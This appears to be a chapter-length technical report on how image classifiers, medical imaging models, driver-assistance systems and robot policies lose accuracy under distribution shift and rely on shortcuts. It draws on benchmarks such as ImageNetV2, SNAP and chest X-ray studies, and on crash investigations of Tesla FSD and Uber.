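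| What the network received | Error, familiar locations | Error, new locations | Loss in points | Relative increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 | 115% |
| Only the animal, cropped out | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 | 140% |
| Cropped, counting a burst of frames as right if any frame was | 5.5% | 12.1% | 6.5 | 118% |

Whether cropping helped depends on the measure. It halved the drop in accuracy in percentage points, but the error rate grew by a larger factor than it did without cropping. A biologist who has to correct the mistakes by hand would care about the drop in percentage points.

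The cropped results also show that the background was not the only problem, since a tight crop contains little of it. The locations differed in lighting, distance to the animals and camera (some used infrared light and others a white flash). The overall mix of species was similar, so class frequencies are an unlikely cause. Because scene and camera changed together, these results can't show how much of the loss came from each. Beery and colleagues also tried penalising the network during training for keeping information about the location, but this did not help.

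*WildIng* (2026) moves further from the training site by adding pictures from the Serengeti to these American ones, so the landscape changes from desert and woodland to savanna. This is closer to what a conservation group faces when it downloads somebody else's model, but it makes the cause of any loss of accuracy even harder to isolate.

The accuracy losses on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and the American camera traps all come from models published by 2018. They show how that generation failed, but they should not be used as error rates for current systems.

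### Most models fall on one line

When Recht and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 against its accuracy on the original test set, the points lay almost on a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similar lines for many other shifts. R², which is 1 when every point is exactly on the line, was 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for satellite pictures taken in later years. For camera traps at new locations, networks first trained on ImageNet followed one line, with an R² of 0.88, and networks trained from scratch followed another, with an R² of 0.54.

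The fit is closest when both accuracies are on a probit scale, which stretches the distances near 0% and 100%. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that would produce such a line. Give every image a difficulty, normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², and give every network a single skill s. If the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, then averaging over the images gives

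accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Undoing Φ leaves a straight-line function of s. A second test set, with its own μ and σ, gives another straight-line function of the same s. Eliminating s gives

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + v

where u depends on the spread of difficulty in the two sets and v mainly on the difference in average difficulty. Take u = 1 and v = −0.4. A network with 84.1% accuracy on the original data then gets 72.6% on the new data, a loss of 11.6 points. A network with 97.7% gets 94.5%, a loss of 3.2. The second network loses much less although it differs from the first only in skill. A shrinking loss from shift therefore doesn't show that newer models use better cues.

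We also can't infer much about what a model has learned from its place on the line relating accuracy on the original distribution to accuracy under shift. Miller and colleagues found that on small pictures of animals and vehicles, old methods such as nearest-neighbour search fall on the same line as deep networks. Training a network for longer, or on more pictures from the same source, moves it along the line but not off it.

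### Effective robustness

To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the original test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test set, and β is the accuracy the line predicts. The table applies Recht and colleagues' formula to three invented models.

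| Model | Original | New | Loss from shift | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80.0% | 72.0% | 8.0 | 68.6% | +3.4 |
| B | 85.0% | 74.2% | 10.8 | 74.2% | 0 |
| C (a modified version of A) | 70.0% | 63.0% | 7.0 | 57.5% | +5.5 |

B is the best choice for classifying the new pictures, although it has no effective robustness. C loses the least accuracy and has the highest effective robustness, yet it is worse than A on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted data that a modification causes. For C, it is 63 − 72 = −9 points.

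Real models behave like C. Networks trained to resist tiny adversarial changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test that counts a model's worst result across several neighbouring video frames. But the ResNet-50 versions had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, including 86 that used a technique meant to improve robustness. A model's resistance to artificial noise and blur was a poor predictor of its resistance to natural changes, and most techniques gave no effective robustness on the natural shifts. Only training on a larger and more varied collection of images helped on several of them. The gains on dataset shifts such as ImageNetV2 were about one or two points, and the size of the collection alone did not guarantee a gain. Of two networks trained with the same 300 million Google images, one gained 1.1 points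 and the other lost 0.2.

### Where the line breaks

The skill-and-difficulty model uses one number to describe how good a network is. One number is not enough for the cups and bowls, because recognising shapes and recognising backgrounds are separate skills. The background classifier beat the shape classifier on the original pictures but did far worse in the café.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) report in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that, in real data as well as invented examples, models with higher accuracy on the original data can have lower accuracy after a shift. They point out that many studies train several versions of a model and keep the one with the best accuracy on the original data, which in these cases means discarding the version that would have done best after the shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy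 on the wrong line* that the correlation can become negative when the training data are noisy and the pictures contain many features irrelevant to the task. Shortcuts make this more likely, since a network that relies on one may not learn the more complex useful features.

Accuracy on familiar data sometimes fails to predict accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues tested networks on tissue slides from a hospital absent from training. Networks that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from the new hospital.

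The choice of test images can also bend the line. ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Networks weaker than ResNet-50 score near chance on it, and accuracy rises steeply among stronger ones. Much of that bend comes from how the photographs were selected.

Several methods try to predict a model's accuracy on unlabelled pictures from a new site, for example by checking how often different models agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) finds that these methods fail on datasets where some attribute of the picture is strongly but misleadingly correlated with the category. They did not fail when the same kind of test used one category at a time, which removes that correlation. The methods are therefore least reliable when a model is using a shortcut, which is when a warning would be most useful.

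### One table, many exposures

In most natural shifts, the objects and the camera change together. In SNAP, the collection of tabletop photographs by Kotseruba and Tsotsos described at the start, the objects stay the same. It has 37,558 pictures, all taken with one Canon camera in light equivalent to an overcast day or twilight.

The scenes are simple, with two to five objects of one kind and little clutter. Yet only two of 23 image classifiers, both versions of CLIP, had an average accuracy comparable to their ImageNet score. The others lost between 10 and 50%. Much of this loss came from pictures that were far too dark or too bright. On well-exposed pictures, eight of the ten best classifiers matched or beat their ImageNet accuracy, so moving from web photographs to a new table did little to lower their accuracy.

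The more informative test uses groups of nearly identical pictures of one scene, taken at the same exposure but with different camera settings. For each group, Kotseruba and Tsotsos divided the standard deviation of a model's score by its mean, and called the group unstable if the ratio was above 1. Some models were unstable on over 20% of the groups, and even the five best were unstable on nearly 10%.

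These percentages probably understate the problem. If each answer scores 1 or 0 and a model is right on a share q of the pictures in a group, the ratio is

√( q(1 − q) ) / q = √( (1 − q) / q )

which is above 1 only when q is below one half. A model that recognises a cup in 12 of 20 nearly identical pictures has a ratio of 0.82 and counts as stable. Settings also leave small real differences behind, since high sensitivity adds noise and a wide aperture blurs whatever is out of focus. But a person would hardly notice them, and the cup has not moved. By the first of the three criteria, that the output stays the same when only the camera changes, every one of these models fails on some scenes.

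People fail differently from models. Kotseruba and Tsotsos showed 8,600 of the pictures to 43 volunteers for a fifth of a second each and asked them to name or count the objects. On average the volunteers got 66% right, while the best of 13 vision-language models, Qwen2-VL-7B, got 77%. The volunteers scored lower mainly because they could only guess when a picture looked black. At the best exposure they got 89% right, compared with 80% for the best model, and on overexposed pictures they outperformed nearly all the models.

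A picture that looks black on a screen can still contain faint differences between pixel values, which a program can use. One large CLIP-trained network was over 70% accurate even on nearly black and nearly white pictures. This is a real ability, but anyone judging the models by average accuracy alone would conclude that they see better than people, even though people did better overall on ordinary pictures.

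SNAP is also narrow. It includes ten kinds of object, one camera and two light levels, and the vision-language models tested on it are small, open ones that have since been superseded. It can't show how a model would handle phone photos taken in a cluttered kitchen.

### Why CLIP did better

CLIP-type models differ from ordinary ImageNet classifiers in that they learn from captions and train on hundreds of millions of varied web pictures. The results on SNAP suggest that the pictures contribute more to their robustness than the captions do. Every classifier above 80% accuracy had at least 200 million parameters and had trained on at least 400 million images. Architecture mattered much less. A vision transformer and the much older VGG-16 did about equally well after training on ImageNet, as did a transformer and a convolutional network after CLIP training on similar amounts of data. Fang and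 colleagues (2022) likewise attributed CLIP's robustness mainly to the diversity of its training images.

Diverse training data could improve accuracy under distribution shift in two ways. Varied pictures might teach a network to rely on what all cups have in common, so that it can recognise a cup in a style that was missing from its training data. Or the training data might already contain the supposedly new style. ImageNet's workers were told to avoid drawings and paintings, so drawings are new to a network trained on ImageNet but not to one trained on pictures from all over the web.

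SNAP contains a clear case of the second kind. Most classifiers failed on mobile phones, because most ImageNet photographs date from before 2009 and show outdated phones. Only CLIP models that had not been trained further on ImageNet recognised modern phones. They had presumably been trained on pictures of modern phones, so it would be odd to call this robustness. The same may apply to exposure, because the network that handled black pictures was trained on LAION, a web collection in which Kotseruba and Tsotsos found more varied camera settings.

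The usual measure of effective robustness does not account for this difference. It compares a model's accuracy on the shifted test set with a line fitted to models trained on ImageNet, for which only the ImageNet test set resembles the training data. Both test sets are samples of the web, so CLIP may have trained on many images like those in either.

Retraining without the suspect pictures can separate the explanations. Suppose, with invented figures, that ImageNet models with 75% accuracy on photographs get 26% on drawings, while a web-trained model with 75% on photographs gets 70% on drawings. Its effective robustness is the difference, 44 points. Suppose also that the same model, retrained after every drawing is deleted from the web collection, scores 75% on photographs and 36% on drawings. Ten points of the advantage remain and must come from something the model learned from photographs.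 The other 34 depended on having trained on drawings. A fair comparison would also train the model on a second copy of the collection with an equal number of random pictures deleted, to check that the smaller size didn't cause the drop.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this type on LAION and concluded that a large part of CLIP's accuracy on unfamiliar styles comes from examples of those styles in the training data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) raises the same suspicion about the standard tests of generalisation, finding that their supposedly separate styles are not well separated and that CLIP does very well on the tests without extra training. This second argument is circumstantial, because a model that generalised well would also score highly.

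LAION-C, a 2025 benchmark, uses newly invented distortions that even web-scale datasets are unlikely to contain. This makes a high score harder to explain by familiarity with the distortions, but it also means the benchmark tests images that few users will ever encounter.

The two explanations can both be true. A network that has to match both photographs and drawings of cups with the word "cup" can't rely on the texture of china, so training on drawings may improve its recognition of shape in general. Whether the model generalised or had seen thousands of drawings makes no difference to someone who wants to sort drawings, but it matters to anyone whose pictures are unlike anything on the web, such as those from a sensor inside a factory. For them, the ten surviving points in the example are a better guide than the 44.

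### What a score supports

A benchmark score supports claims only about the shifts that the benchmark tests. ObjectNet tests household objects in odd poses, so a good score on it doesn't measure how well a model recognizes coyotes at night. Even within one kind of shift, an average can mislead. Beery and colleagues' 41% error is an average over nine new locations, and the error at a tenth could be much higher or lower. Testing on thousands more pictures from the same nine locations would make the average more precise, but it wouldn't show what the error at the tenth would be.

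Goldman and Tsotsos add that many uses demand error rates far below anything these tests can establish. By the standards they cite, a road vehicle should fail no more than once in 100 million hours of driving, whereas the best ImageNet classifiers leave the right answer out of their top five guesses about once in 100 pictures. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since an hour of driving involves many images and other parts of the car may catch a mistake. But very low error rates take very large tests to establish. If a model makes no mistakes on n randomly chosen pictures, one can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. A perfect score on all 50,000 ObjectNet pictures would therefore support a claim of fewer than six errors in 100,000. Establishing a rate below one in 100 million would take a perfect score on 300 million pictures, drawn at random from the place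 where the model will work.

Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that evaluation should focus on how a model reaches its decisions rather than on accuracy. That seems too strong for uses that can tolerate some errors. A biologist with a new camera trap can label 400 pictures drawn at random from its first months and estimate the model's accuracy on pictures from that period to within about five percentage points. She would have to repeat this when the vegetation changes with the season or somebody replaces the camera.

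## Failures in medicine, driving and robotics

Like the biologist with a new camera trap, a hospital that buys a diagnostic model relies on a system trained on other people's pictures. So does anyone who buys a robot or a car with automated steering. When such a system fails, the cause may be the image file, the camera, the site, the choice of training images, or the model's interpretation of the scene. Several of these usually change together in a crash or a misdiagnosis, so investigators can seldom isolate the cause from incident records.

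### Chest X-rays and the hospitals they come from

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and also tested them on X-rays from Indiana University. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from hospitals outside their training data. Networks trained to identify the hospital system an X-ray came from were right more than 99.9% of the time.

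The hospital was a useful cue because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's 42,396 X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's 112,120. Mount Sinai therefore supplied a share a = 0.915 of the pictures with pneumonia but only b = 0.20 of those without. A program that ignores the lungs and simply ranks every Mount Sinai picture above every NIH picture gets

AUC = ½ + (a − b)/2 ≈ 0.86

and Zech and colleagues report 0.861 for this ranking. A network trained on both collections scored 0.931 on new pictures from the same two sources and 0.815 at Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise, because that collection had only about 40 cases of pneumonia.

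Zech and colleagues also built training sets in which one source had ten times as much pneumonia as the other. This raised the networks' scores on new images from those two sources but not on images from Indiana, which is fairly good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue. The cue was available because the choice of images tied pneumonia to a hospital, and differences between the sites, such as the metal letters that technicians place beside the patient, let the networks recognise the hospital.

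In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups built detectors by combining X-rays of infected patients from one source with X-rays of other patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on such collections. The AUC was above 0.99 on held-out images from the same sources but between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from elsewhere. Maps of the influential pixels highlighted text markers and the edges of the image as well as the lungs. Because such maps can mislead, the researchers also edited the images, for example by swapping markers between positive and negative ones. The networks' scores changed, which is stronger evidence of shortcuts than a drop in accuracy alone. The main fault here too is the choice of images.

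In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, though nobody thinks a knee can show either. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The networks could also predict facts that correlate with diet, such as a patient's sex and the clinic that took the X-ray. Some of this information comes from the knee itself, since men's and women's knees differ, and some comes from the clinic. Hill and colleagues could not remove it by preprocessing the images. An AUC of 0.73 can therefore arise without any direct link between the image and the thing predicted, which is a reason for caution about studies that report a newly discovered signal in medical images.

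### How current medical models do elsewhere

Models that read medical images often lose accuracy at new hospitals, but the size of the loss varies. In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) reviewed 86 algorithms tested on outside data. Performance fell for 70 of them, and for 21 it fell by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The review doesn't show how many of these losses came from shortcuts, because the patients and the mix of diseases also differed between hospitals.

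Asadi and colleagues found that the general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026 can often answer medical questions without the picture. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly by keeping a question and its answer options the same but replacing the image with one that fitted a different option. Accuracy dropped sharply, so the models had often been choosing the answer that suited the text. The fault lies partly in the benchmark, whose wording gives answers away, and partly in the models, which give the image too little weight. A model could make the same error when a doctor uploads an unusual scan with a typical case history.

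Specialised models have done better in practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) followed 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used an AI system and 5.7 when they did not, without calling back more women for further tests. The radiologists chose when to use the system, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that statistical adjustment missed. But a model that mainly recognised hospitals would be unlikely to have produced this result across 12 sites.

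### Cars in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes while a driver supervises. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, or NHTSA, opened an investigation into FSD after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla's FSD relies only on cameras to detect what is ahead. In mid-2021 Tesla began to phase out radar and introduced a "degradation detection system", which is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is impaired. The alleged defect is that this system fails to detect the impairment or to warn the driver appropriately.

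The distinction matters because no amount of training can recover light that the sensor did not record. Direct sunlight can drive a group of pixels to their maximum value, and then a road with a car on it and a road without one give the same numbers. Fog works more gradually. An object's contrast against the background falls with its distance d roughly as

C = C₀ e^(−3d/V)

where V is the visibility in metres. With a visibility of 100 metres, a car 50 metres ahead keeps 22% of its contrast and one at 150 metres keeps about 1%. A foggy road can therefore look empty whether it is or not. But saturated pixels and low contrast are themselves visible in the picture, so a program can in principle learn that it should not trust what it sees.

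By March 2026 the investigation covered nine crashes, with one death and one reported injury. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's documents showed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update the day after it reported a fatal crash, and by its own analysis the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also believes limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting.

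This is good evidence that the camera link failed, since the regulator examined the conditions of each crash. It is weaker evidence about the model, because nobody has published a test that separates what the cameras failed to record from what the software failed to recognise. NHTSA pursues this question in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July. The agency asks how far the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, which conditions it cannot recognise, and how much time passes between the first sign of trouble and an alert. It also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", but the letter does not disclose what the document concludes.

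NHTSA (2026) upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis in March, covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, this step typically precedes a recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October, still describes the investigation as under way and lists no recall for the visibility problem. The December 2023 recall of about two million Teslas concerned a different product, Autopilot, and its safeguards against inattentive drivers.

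The October crash shows that early reports can leave the cause of an incident unclear. A Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed Californian motorway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed FSD was active. If it was, the fault could lie in the cameras, in the recognition of an unusual road layout, or in the system that should have noticed a sleeping driver.

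### Pictures taken for objects

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues projected images of people onto a road and briefly inserted road signs into the video on a digital billboard. Two commercial driver-assistance systems, one from Tesla and one from Mobileye, responded to such images as if they were real. The researchers could compare the same road with and without the projection, so there is little doubt about the cause. The cameras recorded the light correctly, but the systems misjudged its source. The tests are weak evidence about current cars, which run different software.

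Two cameras or a laser scanner can show that a projected pedestrian or a painted hole is flat. A stop sign on a billboard is harder to reject, because a real stop sign is also flat. The real sign is binding because a road authority put it up for the traffic in that lane, which distance measurements can't show. Nassi and colleagues proposed a check that combines evidence about a detected object's brightness, surface, depth and fit with its surroundings. They report that it separated real objects from projected ones almost perfectly. An attacker who knew about the check might fool it more often, and so might an ordinary advertisement that happened to fit its surroundings.

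### A pedestrian whom the sensors detected

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the crash report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the car's software did.

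Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and lidar soon afterwards. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unidentified object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path. It treated unidentified objects as stationary. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid false alarms. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

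The range sensors had detected an object but had not identified it, and the software needed a classification to predict the pedestrian's path. The car's logs recorded the classification at each moment, so the evidence for this fault is unusually strong. It reveals less about what vision models learn, because much of the damage came from rules that people had written. A program that kept the pedestrian's earlier positions could have detected that something was moving into the car's lane without classifying it. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and counted Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors.

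### Robots that follow the background

Robot developers increasingly use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and return movements. They adapt such a model to a new job by training it on demonstrations. Suppose a blue towel lies in the background of every demonstration of "put the cup on the left" and is absent whenever the cup goes to the right. The towel then identifies the task as reliably as the instruction does, so the model can ignore the instruction and still imitate every demonstration.

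Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, tested this by crossing the cues. If T is the task in the instruction and Z the irrelevant cue, training contains only the pairs

(T_A, Z_A) and (T_B, Z_B)

and the test uses (T_A, Z_B) and (T_B, Z_A). They counted how often the robot completed the instructed task and, separately, how often it attempted the task that matched the cue. On a real robot, they first paired the colour of the cup with its destination, then added the towel. The last column gives the success rate after a change in training described below.

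| Cue tied to the task | Model | Success, familiar pairs | Success, crossed pairs | Followed the cue | Crossed success after remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cup colour | SmolVLA | 95.0% | 77.5% | 0% | 95.0% |
| Cup colour | SmolVLA-V1 | 95.0% | 57.5% | 17.5% | 87.5% |
| Cup colour and towel | SmolVLA | 100% | 47.5% | 27.5% | 92.5% |
| Cup colour and towel | SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

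SmolVLA-V1, which uses an older vision-language model, succeeded on every familiar pair and failed on every crossed one. The cause is clear here because the robot made the movement that belonged to the other instruction. Each result for crossed pairs comes from 40 trials of one trained copy of a model, so the smaller differences mean little.

The separate count of cue-following is essential because success rates alone can't distinguish models that follow the cue from models that fail for another reason. In a simulated test where the background colour was the cue, SmolVLA's success fell from 98% to 5%, yet it never attempted the wrong task. The unfamiliar combination disrupted it in some other way. Four other models fell to zero in the same test, but they followed the background every time.

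Gerigk and colleagues also found that models trained on the same demonstrations differed greatly. When the camera's viewpoint was the cue, π0 followed it in 99% of crossed trials and SmolVLA in none. The choice of training images therefore made the shortcut available, while the model's design and earlier training affected whether it took it. To see where this happens inside a model, they compared its internal state h on a crossed example with its average states for the two familiar pairs, one sharing the instruction (c_task) and the other the cue (c_cue):

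m = ( ‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖ ) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

A positive m means that the state is closer to the cue's state. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint, m closely tracked how often the robot followed the cue. Blocking the flow of information from the image at different layers showed that the cue enters early. In the more robust models, later layers use the instruction to correct its influence.

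Their remedy adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the image embeddings, while the visual part of the model is trained to make it fail. This keeps the embeddings shifting, so the instruction becomes a more reliable guide to the task than the image. For π0, this raised success on crossed viewpoints from 0% to 48%. For the related π0.5, it worked in only two of three training runs and lowered average success on familiar pairs from 66% to 45%. A linear probe could still identify the task from the images afterwards, so the information was still there but the policy had mostly stopped using it. The researchers chose the strength of the remedy partly by its success on crossed pairs. Someone who doesn't know the cue can't tune it this way and would probably see a smaller improvement.

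### Directing attention to the right objects

Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, tried to prevent robot policies from relying on the background without knowing which background cue they might use. They trained a small network on human annotations to produce a mask of the parts of an image that matter for an instruction, such as the robot's gripper and the mug. While a policy was training, an extra loss term penalised attention to anything outside the mask. The trained policy took ordinary images as input and didn't need the mask.

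The test added three to five irrelevant objects to the table. These are average success rates over eight simulated tasks, calculated from the published results for each task:

| Model | Ordinary training, familiar scene | Ordinary training, added objects | With masks, familiar scene | With masks, added objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolVLA | 78% | 34% | 82% | 64% |
| OpenVLA | 61% | 27% | 65% | 50% |
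| π0.5 | 83% | 41% | 88% | 71% |
| Motus | 86% | 53% | 89% | 79% |

On a real robot, π0.5 averaged 60% over five tasks in familiar scenes and 27% with distractions such as spare furniture parts or an open cabinet door. Training with masks raised these figures to 69% and 53%.

Sun and colleagues attribute the losses to shortcuts, but their evidence is weaker than the evidence from crossed cues. They did not tie any particular cue to the task, and added objects can also hide the target or block the arm. Their main evidence is that the attention of an ordinarily trained π0.5 overlapped little with the parts of the image that people had marked as relevant. But the overlap was almost as low in familiar scenes (0.170 on a scale from 0 to 1) as in cluttered ones (0.159), although the robot succeeded twice as often in the familiar scenes. Attention is also an unreliable measure of what a model uses.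 When Gerigk and colleagues directly penalised attention to the image, π0 still followed the visual cue in 68% of crossed trials.

The evidence that masks improve performance is stronger than the evidence for the explanation. Both versions of a policy faced equally cluttered tables, so obstruction can't explain the difference between them. Much of the original performance loss must have come from how the policies used the image.

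### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Testing at a new site has the longest record, and it revealed flaws in the detectors of pneumonia and COVID-19. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that it can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital, for example if both hospitals use portable machines for their sickest patients. A model that does well at both might still fail at a hospital with different practices.

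Crossing cues on purpose gives clearer answers and can take little effort, as with the towel. But the tester has to suspect a cue first, and Hill and colleagues' knee X-rays show how many cues there may be. It makes sense to start with whatever differed between data collection sessions, such as the room, the camera or the operator.

Independent sensors help to the extent that they fail at different times:

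P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(radar misses, given that the camera missed)

If a camera and a second sensor each miss one object in 100 and their failures are unrelated, both miss one in 10,000. If the second sensor misses half the objects the camera misses, both miss one in 200. Radar suits glare and fog because they interfere far less with radio waves than with visible light. Lidar loses range in fog because it uses light. In Tempe, all the sensors fed one program, so its classification errors affected everything they detected.

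Stated limits of use often fail when they depend on people's attention. Tesla tells drivers to stay fully attentive, yet CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reports that NBC News identified 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas. Cars can enforce attention with a cabin camera, but this is another vision system with its own limits. Digital Trends reports that, according to Tesla's manual, the camera's monitoring does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), monitoring will work more often with hats and sunglasses, but will be less strict in the faster driving modes. The notes attribute a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions to a new encoder trained on millions of internet videos, but no outside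 test supports that figure yet. Software can also enforce a limit itself, for example by refusing to engage in fog. This does not rely on the driver's attention, but the software must be able to recognise fog.

Monitoring for changed inputs has the same dependence. Tesla's degradation detection is a monitor of this type, and even the updated version might have helped in only a third of the crashes. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied such monitoring in medicine in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, using the arrival of COVID-19 in chest X-rays as a natural test. They found that tracking a model's accuracy alone was a poor way to detect changed inputs, and that detection from the images depended heavily on how many were available. A busy hospital may therefore notice a new scanner or disease long before a small clinic does.

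Operators also need to check that a repair has worked. Anews' *US safety regulator opens probe following reports of burn injuries* (2026) also reports that Waymo's driverless cars had passed school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo finished updating its software in November 2025, but most of the incidents the regulator, NHTSA, identified in its earlier investigation happened after that. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of the remedy. It has not established whether the cars failed to recognise the buses or recognised them and chose the wrong action.

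### Comparison with people

Human drivers also crash in fog, and radiologists miss tumours. A hospital or regulator has to choose between alternatives, so it needs to compare how much harm each one causes. A model that relies partly on shortcuts can still do less harm than the people it assists or replaces.

Medicine has the best evidence of this kind. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Interval cancers are found between screening rounds, and screening may have missed them. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI support was not meaningfully worse and greatly reduced radiologists' workload. The trial tested one AI system in one national screening programme.

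In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared crash rates over 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars with human benchmarks for the same areas. They report 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The researchers work for Waymo, and the figure is uncertain because serious crashes are rare, but it is a measured rate and puts the school-bus failures in the context of Waymo's overall safety record.

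A system with a low overall crash rate can still be dangerous in some conditions. In an invented example, assisted cars have 0.3 crashes per million miles in clear weather and 10 in fog, while unassisted drivers have 0.92 and 5. If 2% of all miles are foggy, assisted cars have 0.49 crashes per million miles overall and unassisted drivers have 1.0. Assistance halves the total number of crashes but doubles the number in fog. If drivers took over in fog, the overall rate would fall further, to 0.39. The comparison with human drivers therefore justifies using the system in clear weather but not in fog.

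A fault in shared software can also do more widespread harm than one driver's misjudgement in glare, because it can affect every car that meets the same conditions. Estimating the risk from the nine crashes under investigation requires knowing the distance driven. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its cars' monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would allow an overall crash rate to be calculated. A comparison with human drivers in poor visibility would also need the number of miles driven in glare, fog and dust.
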